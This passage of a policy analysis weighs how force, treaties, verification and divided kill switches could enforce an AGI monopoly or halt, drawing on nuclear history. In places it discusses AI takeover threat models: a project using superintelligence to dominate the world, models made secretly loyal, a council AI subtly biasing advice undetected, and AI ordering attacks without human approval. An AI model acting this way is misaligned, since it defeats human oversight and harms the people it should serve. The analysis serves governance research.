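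Other RAND researchers want to make all such attacks less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could survive without being first to AGI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint.

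### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country that had built an atomic bomb, which is the kind of lead an exclusive AGI project would want. Some people wanted to use force to preserve that lead. In a January 1946 memorandum, General Groves argued that a realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that wasn't a firm ally before they became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

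The Truman administration never adopted such a policy, and for much of the period it couldn't have carried one out. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

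American intelligence also misjudged how much time was left before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have one by the middle of 1953, but they tested one in August 1949.

The debate over preventive war continued after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the speech. A week later, Truman told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

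A four-year lead was therefore not enough for the United States to stop its main rival, even though it had the most destructive weapon in the world. An AGI project would face the same timing problem even if AGI gave it a safer way to disable rivals, because it would have to act before it knew exactly how close they were.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to large reactors, and no country could do such work for itself. MAGIC, the multinational AGI laboratory, would follow the same principle.

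Baruch insisted that anyone who broke the rules should face swift punishment and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations and might use it to punish the Soviets. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the demand was pointless because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and other countries could go to war with or without a vote.

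The two sides also disagreed over who should disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. The Soviets would have had to open their country to foreign inspectors and give up their own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that banned the weapons and had all existing bombs destroyed within three months, with the details of inspection to be settled later. The Americans would then have had to destroy their bombs before they could check whether anyone else was building them.

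In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without the Soviets, so the vote made no difference.

MIRI's agreement deals with the veto by letting any member attack on its own, which is close to what Acheson thought would happen anyway. It also requires the United States and China to stop frontier training at the same time. An exclusive national project would make the dispute over timing much worse than it was in 1946, because the project would keep AGI for itself, while Baruch promised that the Americans would eventually give up their bombs.

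### What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

Governments have attacked several nuclear programmes in countries that didn't yet have the bomb. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Many people still cite the raid as proof that a single strike can end a nuclear programme.

The evidence from Iraq suggests that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor intensified Iraq's effort to build a bomb. In a 2011 study, Braut-Hegghammer found that this work had been disorganised and lacked firm political support before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret and much larger programme to enrich uranium, which didn't need a reactor. The programme was making progress when the 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections ended it. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians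 and international inspectors would have been watching it, which weakens the argument from the raid's defenders that it denied Iraq a source of plutonium.

Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007 it bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria had relied on North Korean help to build it, and there is no public evidence that it tried again. Israel said nothing about the raid for more than ten years, so the Syrian government could deny that anything important had happened and didn't have to retaliate.

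Sabotage hasn't stopped Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, broke about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut the power at Natanz. Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, close to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

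The bombing of June 2025 did far more damage. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Both estimates have been hard to check without inspectors at the bombed sites.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA still didn't know whether the uninspected plant at Isfahan contained nuclear material. The attacks wrecked the plants inspectors had been watching, but nobody outside Iran can say how close the country now is to a bomb.

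The raid on Syria worked because the country had one known reactor and couldn't easily build another. A Chinese AI project would be more like Iran's nuclear programme, with many sites, its own experts and a government determined to continue. Data centres are easier to bomb than underground enrichment plants, and an embargo could make the chips hard to replace. But the staff would remember how to train the model, and a copy of its weights could survive on a drive elsewhere.

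### Which programmes states choose to attack

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do either if the two countries had already fought each other or had very different foreign policies, or if the target was a harsh autocracy.

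States seem to attack the nuclear programmes of countries they already fear. This makes sense for nuclear weapons, because a hostile country is more likely to use a bomb against them. But uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who built it, so an enforcer acting on that danger should be as willing to stop a friend as an enemy. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect this. The United States objected to Israel's nuclear programme in the 1960s but never bombed it, and by 1970 it had stopped pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

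### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

| Measure | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| Refusing to trade | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it |
| Spying on a project by hacking | No general ban in international law |
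| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Generally a use of force |
| Seizing chips on another state's territory | Unlawful without that state's consent or UN authority |
| Air strike on a data centre | Use of force |

Many lawyers think a state may defend itself shortly before an attack. The traditional test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote in the 1840s about a British raid on an American steamboat. He said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no other choice and no time to deliberate. In 2004 a UN panel accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said a state facing a more distant danger should go to the Security Council.

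The raid on Osirak failed this test. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter. The case for bombing Iran in 2025 also looked weak by this test, because American intelligence agencies had said that March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Council didn't condemn those attacks, but the United States could have vetoed a resolution condemning them.

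Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on Article 51. They argue that superintelligence would be so dangerous, and might arrive so quickly, that states may have to act before it exists. Some lawyers would support part of this argument, because they think a state may use its last chance to stop an attack even if the attack is still some way off. But a developer that trains a dangerous model by mistake isn't planning an attack, and a training run that takes three months leaves time to ask the Security Council.

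Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rules to change once governments understand the danger, and say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. An exclusive project should be wary of this argument, because if building superintelligence counts as an attack on everyone else, every other country has the right to defend itself against the project.

A treaty couldn't solve the legal problem either. States can't sign away the rights of a country that hasn't joined, and Article 103 makes the UN Charter prevail over any other agreement. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty could consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but a government facing an air strike would probably say it had withdrawn its consent.

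The UN Security Council could declare an AI project a threat to peace, as it did with North Korea's nuclear programme. This would need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of these permanent members can veto sanctions or military action against itself, although it has to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes.

### Small states, middle powers and nuclear powers

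How well force would work depends mostly on who is building the forbidden project.

| | Small state | Middle power | Nuclear-armed great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI chips | Imports them | Imports most of them | Makes or designs its own |
| Effect of an embargo | Could end a large project | Slows the project | Slows the project and hurts the enforcers |
| Effect of air strikes | Could destroy every important site | Delay, then rebuilding in secret | Delay and a risk of nuclear war |
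| UN approval for force | Possible | Depends on its allies | The target may have a veto |

Enforcers would seldom need to bomb a small state. It has to import its chips, and a foreign company probably owns its data centres, so that company's government could order the company to close them. Force might be necessary if the state had already smuggled in enough chips for a dangerous training run. Force would then have a reasonable chance of success, as it did in Syria, and the Security Council might even approve it.

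A middle power can retaliate without nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. It expected the strike to work, but feared that North Korea would start a war that could kill huge numbers of people in South Korea, and chose to negotiate. Other middle powers are protected by their importance to the chip industry. An exclusive project could hardly bomb the Netherlands or South Korea, since it would need Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips.

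An exclusive Western project would most need to stop China, which has the researchers, a growing chip industry and companies only months behind the American leaders. China had around 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not make it safe to attack or coerce such a country. The attacker would have to find and disable nearly every warhead at once, with a plan it could never test under real conditions, while the defender used decoys, moved its weapons and kept its control systems off the internet. Fearon thinks a country with a great advantage in conventional weapons couldn't use it to coerce even North Korea.

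Someone who applies the survival standard might still favour an attack. Suppose bombing China's data centres carried a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, which is five million deaths on average. If the attack also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. But this calculation assumes that the attack would prevent a catastrophe, and the nuclear record suggests it would more probably delay one. If China rebuilt its data centres underground within two years and rushed to train its next model, the attack could make extinction more likely.

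The United States had a better opportunity in the early 1960s, before China had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but the Soviets weren't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

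## Designing the enforcement to need less coercion

Governments have most reason to resist an AGI monopoly when they gain nothing from it and can't check what it is doing. Giving them a share of the benefits and a way to check could reduce the enforcers' need for embargoes, spies and bombs. The table lists six design choices, the coercion each could replace or restrain, and the tests of legitimacy each would help the enforcers pass.

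| Design choice | What it could replace or restrain | Tests it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing profits and access | Embargoes and threats against outsiders | Legal authority, proportion |
| Separating the enforcers from the project | A project policing its own competitors | Accountability, equal application |
| Dividing control of switches and weights | Misuse by one government | Accountability, reversibility |
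| Verification that reveals little | Intrusive inspections and spying | Necessity, proportion |
| Publishing research | Clearances and secrecy laws | Accountability, equal application |
| Time limits and exit rules | Permanent emergency powers | Reversibility |

### Paying outsiders to accept the ban

A government that profits from a ban has less reason to hide chips. MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, sets aside 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half in proportion to population. These countries could also buy access to some models, and the project would promise to respect their sovereignty and give them a fair share of any resources that AI made valuable.

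Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified. A country of eight million people would receive about $310 million, or $39 a person. India would receive about $9 billion, or a little over $6 a person. These payments might satisfy a country with no hope of building AGI, but not one that thought it was giving up its independence.

If states join willingly, the ban has a better legal basis, and the payments reduce the harm to those it shuts out. But the project's own voters would decide, by a two-thirds majority, which countries were in good standing. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67 per cent of the equity, so they could cut off a country that had obeyed every rule. An independent tribunal would be a fairer judge. The project could also make its promise to pay harder to break by paying several years in advance into a fund that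 the recipients controlled.

### Keeping the inspectors apart from the project

Under the Intelsat plan, a company that wanted to train a model above the limit would need permission from the project, its competitor. The project's members would also vote on how to enforce the rules.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply with nuclear agreements but leaves enforcement to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AGI treaty could likewise have one body to build AGI, another to inspect everyone, including the project, and a third to decide on penalties, so that someone outside the project could find it at fault.

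A chip that blocks forbidden work combines inspection with punishment, so whoever controls it can also use it for blackmail. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a milder arrangement in which a country's own chips issue its licences while foreign inspectors monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't withhold one.

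An inspectorate that is independent on paper can still be compromised by who staffs and funds it. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, but it depended on American technicians, some of whom were spies. An AI inspectorate would need its own budget and engineers who weren't hoping for a job at the project. Such engineers would be hard to find if the project were the only legal employer for frontier work.

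### Dividing the switches and the model

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The US government might refuse this, so in a footnote he suggests a weaker version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method. Suppose any two of five countries should be able to unlock the model together. A computer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key, and gives each country a different point on the line. Any two countries can use their points to draw the line and find the key, but a single point fits infinitely many lines and reveals nothing about the key.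 A more complicated curve raises the number of countries needed to three, four or all five.

This protects stored copies, but a model has to be decrypted before it can run. A government that seized the computers while they were running the model might be able to copy the weights or keep it running. Rules built into the hardware could help. Under the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the chip's owner, "a quorum of states", or anyone in between could set the rules for a chip's supervising processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists guaranteeing sovereignty and the balance of power as possible uses. A promise to respect a country's sovereignty would be more credible if the chips enforced it, although early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

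### Who would have to help misuse the system

If a president wanted to switch off a law-abiding country's data centres until it accepted a trade deal, the number of people who would have to cooperate would depend on who controls the switch.

| | One state controls the switch | Five states hold separate vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give the order | One head of government | Five heads of government |
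| Who must authorise it with a key | A few officials in one agency | Officials in five agencies |
| Who must identify the chips | That agency's staff | Staff from all five countries |
| Who could block it | One country's courts and legislature, if they find out in time | Any of the five governments, or its courts and legislature |

If one state controls the switch, its president might need only a dozen people to cooperate, and could dismiss any who refused. If five states each held a veto, the president would also need the consent of four foreign leaders, who don't have to obey. The president could still threaten or bribe them, steal their keys, or get the manufacturer to install a backdoor that bypasses the vetoes.

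The same vetoes make justified action harder. Suppose governments decide independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a particular misuse and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a justified shutdown.

| Rule | Chance that the misuse goes ahead | Chance that the justified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides | 20% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

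Five vetoes almost eliminate the misuse, but they also block two in five justified shutdowns. Letting any three of the five states decide prevents more misuse and blocks fewer justified shutdowns than relying on one state. The numbers are only illustrative, and real allies don't decide independently. If the other four governments always followed Washington, five vetoes would be no safer than one, so the choice of veto holders matters more than their number.

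Vetoes also slow enforcement. If each government had an even chance of replying on any given day, the chance that all five would reply on the first day would be about 3 per cent. It would reach 72 per cent by the end of the fourth day, when a week-long training run would be more than half finished. A country caught cheating could also veto its own punishment, so it should lose its vote in that case. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can't vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection.

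Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the original Intelsat broke deadlocks. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the United States still needed allies, but the Europeans could only delay these decisions, not block them.

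Sixty days is too long for a hidden training run. An AGI treaty could instead let three of the five states order a 72-hour shutdown and require all five to extend it, which would limit the damage from a misused order. Pausing the project itself could require fewer votes than cutting off another country's hospitals and banks.

### Checking compliance without seeing secrets

Inspectors often need only a yes or no answer, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how two rival states could get that answer without giving up their secrets:

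1. As a data centre works, trusted hardware turns its code and data into short digital fingerprints, called cryptographic commitments. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, which don't reveal the contents.
2. Later, the developer brings the code and data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre makes new fingerprints and compares them with the old ones. A match proves that the developer has brought the real material.
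4. The inspectors' tests run on the material inside the centre, and only the results come out.

This also protects the inspectors' secrets. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who has seen the test can train a model to pass it. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which each side's data stayed private. But the demonstration used commercial technology that wasn't designed to keep out the United States or China.

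Baker and colleagues set out six approaches that states could combine, so that one failure wouldn't ruin the whole system.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | A rival may have made the chips, and flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
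| Physical sensors | Meters check whether power use fits the declared work | Small violations disappear in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well, and better lie detectors would invite abuse |
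| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The approaches that rely on people could start soonest, and the technical ones still need a lot of work. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the protection of every specialised security module they had obtained. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them could cost about $120 billion.

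The same study warns that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. It therefore limits verification to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. This threshold leaves smaller users alone, but it is too high to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

A software update could remove the privacy protection by making equipment that reports whether a run is too large also report who ordered it. Every party should therefore have to inspect and approve any new code. Plan A's privacy protection is weak. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan guarantees consumers a service that keeps none of their data, but limits that service to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows up to 100 billion for services without such protection. Nothing in the plan would make either government keep the guarantee. The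 AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with private services on a much larger share of the chips.

### Publishing research instead of guarding it

A project that published its methods would have little need for lifelong secrecy agreements or restrictions on former staff. Plan A relies on this openness, which would also let outside scientists look for dangerous training methods and for signs that someone had made a model secretly loyal to one person.

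Openness also helps governments that cheat. Under Plan A, companies would publish methods that the governments had forbidden anyone to use, and a government that left the agreement could start using them all at once. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore proposed that only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods, and that sharing them be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would also work in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could secretly exploit it. The planners added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

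An exclusive project would have to keep its training methods secret, but it could publish its safety tests, accident reports, the rules it trains its models to follow and every enforcement action it takes. Outsiders could then judge its conduct, although they would have to trust the inspectors about anything that depended on the secret methods. The project's leaders could stop publishing at any time, so the treaty should treat a missed report as a violation.

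### Setting an end date

The United States agreed to a time limit on its control of the original Intelsat. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the country had 60.1 per cent of the votes and an American company managed the system. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and transferred management to Intelsat itself by 1979.

Forethought explains that the United States cared most about early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use, and gave up later influence to get a quick agreement. Everyone also expected the American technical lead to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AGI to grow would have much less reason to accept the same bargain.

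MacAskill's draft would replace its interim terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. But five years after AGI, the project might be far more powerful than the countries trying to renegotiate. Those countries would have a stronger position if the deadline came before the project trained a model that could automate AI research.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how arms control and environmental treaties end. None of them specified what achievement would make the treaty unnecessary. They mostly said how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke then graded several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training, including these four:

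| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date for relaxing the limit is simple, but companies can spend the final months preparing to race. Opponents of relaxing the limit could stage an incident. Progress in safety is the best measure of the danger, but experts don't yet agree on how much would be enough.

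Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would use the time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building one would have time to respond. MIRI's agreement requires 12 months' notice, which would give the remaining members longer to secure the departing country's chips.

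Finke designed a limit that would bind both China and the NATO countries. If a ban instead protected an exclusive project, the project would still have its models, chips and years of experience after the ban expired. Its rivals would be legally free to compete but might have no chance of catching up. A meaningful exit would have to end the project's privileges as well as the ban, perhaps by splitting the project into competing companies or giving every member a copy of its models.

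### When the project is stronger than its enforcers

Votes, payments and expiry dates work only while someone can make the project obey. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers it a serious possibility that the first AGI project would become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated enough. It recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under temporary rules. But whoever controlled a superintelligence could ignore the coalition, as could a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

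Defenders of divided control reply that a physical veto doesn't depend on the project's good faith. Placing the chips in several countries helps, but under MacAskill's even split, the United States would still have half the computing power if it seized the data centres on its own territory. A training run would take about twice as long, but it could continue unless the other founders' kill switches worked.

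Plan A goes further by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other regularly sent "continue" messages. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* identifies three ways this could fail.

The first is slow detection. Plan A holds back software while the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If an explosion would have taken a year at the start, it would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Governments that needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late.

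The attack could also fail. A government planning to break the agreement could disable the shut-off mechanism in advance, or send troops to defend its data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up, the United States might have to rely on China to help destroy Europe's chips.

The last problem is that the other side may decide not to attack. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in retaliation, so the fear that prevents nuclear war would discourage enforcement here. Each country could keep some older chips in storage, but China would be left with about a tenth of America's computing power, down from about half. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove the people who could stop a mistaken attack.

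Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that even perfect monitoring wouldn't hold the agreement together. Inspectors can show that a country broke a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Either side might also be tempted to strike first in a crisis if data centres are easy for a rival to destroy. Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

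*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before one side threatens destruction. In the scenario, a disagreement over a new training method ends with the two presidents bargaining and yelling at each other. The AI Futures Project replied that this would still be better than the current race and invited proposals for a better procedure. Friedman would begin with narrower commitments, limited inspections, outside arbitration and concessions that either side could withdraw.

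Starting small would let governments test the switches and the arbitration while failure was still tolerable. But it would take time, and the vetoes are useful only if governments install them before the project can defeat them.

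## Is the enforcement apparatus a greater threat than the project?

Until an exclusive project builds AGI, its enforcers are probably more dangerous than the project. They can already search data centres, cut off chip supplies and send people to prison, while the project has only a better version of the AI that everyone uses. If the project reaches superintelligence, it may become more powerful than any enforcer. Either the enforcers or the project could also exist without the other.

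| | Enforcement without a project | A project without enforcement | An exclusive project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A worldwide halt | A company that wins an open race | Intelsat for AGI |
| What its leaders control | Chips, inspections and penalties | The most capable AI | All of these |
| Who could expose abuse | Companies, courts and member governments | Regulators and rivals close behind | Staff, inspectors and partner governments |
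| How leaders could take lasting power | By turning surveillance and chip switches on opponents | By using superintelligence before anyone can respond | Either way |

### The case that the apparatus is more dangerous

The enforcement apparatus would reach far more people than the project. The project might employ a few thousand, but its enforcers would have power over every company with a large data centre, every researcher who could help a rival, and every country whose banks and hospitals ran on chips that could be switched off remotely. If ordinary computers became capable of training dangerous AI, the enforcers would have a reason to watch everyone.

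The apparatus could also outlast its purpose. A ban meant to last until AI is safe has no obvious end, because each new model the project builds is another dangerous system to keep from everyone else. The officials best placed to judge when the danger had passed would have a reason not to say so, because they would lose their jobs when the ban ended.

In Forethought's 2024 analysis of a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that eliminating its rivals would remove checks on its power. Competing laboratories have the expertise to notice if a rival's model is secretly loyal to its makers, and a reason to tell people. They also have to sell their best models to keep their customers, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker. The project would probably also be closer to the government, since a president can work more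 closely with one project than with several.

A single project could imitate some benefits of competition. It could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would last, because the project's leaders could change its policy of selling access, whereas companies in a competitive market must sell access to stay in business. They had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

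AI also makes coercive power easier to abuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that people who want to seize a government have always needed many others to help. With enough capable AI, they might need almost nobody. For example, if a country trained its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, that person could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers. The leaders of an exclusive project would have highly capable AI, and its enforcers would have the legal right to enter buildings, seize chips and shut down competitors.

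The profile includes an invented scenario in which a company gains this kind of influence without a coup. The American government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president wants to block the company's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and Chinese dominance, and the proposal is dropped. The council's AI is subtly favouring the company, but less advanced models can't detect the bias. An independent developer with equally good AI might have detected it.

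Unchecked power could also change the people who hold it. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others who can object, leave or fight back. The leaders of an exclusive project would escape much of that pressure because they would have no competitors and might soon need few workers. The job would attract people who wanted that freedom. Even if the leaders stayed benevolent, everyone else would live at their mercy. An international coalition would be better, but if AI advanced quickly there might be no time to seek its citizens' consent.

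MacAskill has similar doubts about the Intelsat plan. The proposal on Forethought's site lists three main ones: this would be an unusual way to govern a technology, the organisation might be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. MacAskill now also thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly if the supply of chips doesn't grow. A monopoly would then be less useful, since much of its purpose is to let the developer slow down during a sudden acceleration.

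### The case that the project is more dangerous

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of data centres and researchers under their proposed agreement, but think the present race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If the race continues, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with very little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. If the superintelligence obeyed them, those people might have more economic and military power than anyone else on Earth, and far more than the director of a chip inspectorate would have.

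Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could come to rule without any enforcement apparatus:

1. Its developers have to decide who has the final say over what the AGI does. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the project soon has superintelligence and nobody else does.
3. The project could use it to automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
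4. The board could then give some of its power back, but nobody could make it do so.

A project that could do all this wouldn't need a chip register or foreign inspectors first. It could build its own enforcement apparatus afterwards and have AI run it.

The argument depends on progress being very fast, lasting a long time and needing little help from outside the project. Forethought says nobody knows whether this will happen. It also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. This would be harder if the project were a coalition that already included the whole chip supply chain. The Intelsat plan would create only part of such a coalition, because its founders include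 four countries essential to the chip industry but not Taiwan.

A project could dominate the world without an enforcement apparatus, but an apparatus would make this easier. It would keep challengers further behind and give the project more time before anyone could resist.

Defenders of a single project can also reply that few people control frontier AI now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and an American-led group of allies, which would get the most advanced chips first. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one, but its plan wouldn't ban private developers from frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project could shut out its rivals just by taking most of the computing power. A monopoly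 created that way would need fewer inspectors and police. But going from four projects to one would still be a big change, because four projects can watch one another.

Governments could also stop one project from dominating without banning the others. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. These rules would need enforcers too, but those enforcers would restrain the most powerful developer instead of protecting it.

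### Which of MIRI's arguments would justify a monopoly

MIRI defends enforcing a halt rather than a monopoly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research rejects an American national project because it would race to build superintelligence that nobody could control, and because it could provoke a war and might lead to lasting authoritarian rule. The *Summary* says that leaving AI to lightly regulated companies may carry a slightly lower risk of such rule, but it considers that path much too dangerous too. Supporters of an exclusive project can therefore use only some of MIRI's arguments.

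| Argument for enforcing a halt | Does it also support a monopoly? |
|---|---|
| It keeps superintelligence out of the hands of a few people | No, because the project would build it and a few people might control it |
| Governments already ban some dangerous technologies | Partly, but the project would be exempt from this ban |
| Enforcement need not affect ordinary people while training takes many specialised chips | Yes, for as long as that remains true |
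| Countries can share control and keep the enforcers' powers narrow | Yes for a multinational project, much less for a national one |
| It gains time for safety research and better institutions | Only if the project uses its lead to slow down |

The second argument is that banning one more technology wouldn't lead to global totalitarianism, any more than nuclear treaties did. It comes from *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But a footnote there specifies that the ban would also apply to governments. Anyone who uses the comparison to defend an exclusive project has to drop that condition.

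The third argument would also fail sooner under a monopoly, because the project would continue the algorithm research that MIRI would restrict. Whenever one of its methods leaked, the enforcers would have to search for smaller sites.

MIRI thinks the risk of lasting authoritarian rule would be fairly low if countries jointly built the means to stop AI development, but higher if one side already had a decisive advantage when development stopped. This supports starting with a shared halt and perhaps allowing a jointly monitored project later, but gives little support to a national project that promises to share control after it wins. MIRI also doubts that the winner would keep control, because it expects the AI systems to end up with the power.

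### An invented example of the trade-off

A monopoly could be worth having even if it makes dictatorship more likely, provided it prevents enough catastrophes. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

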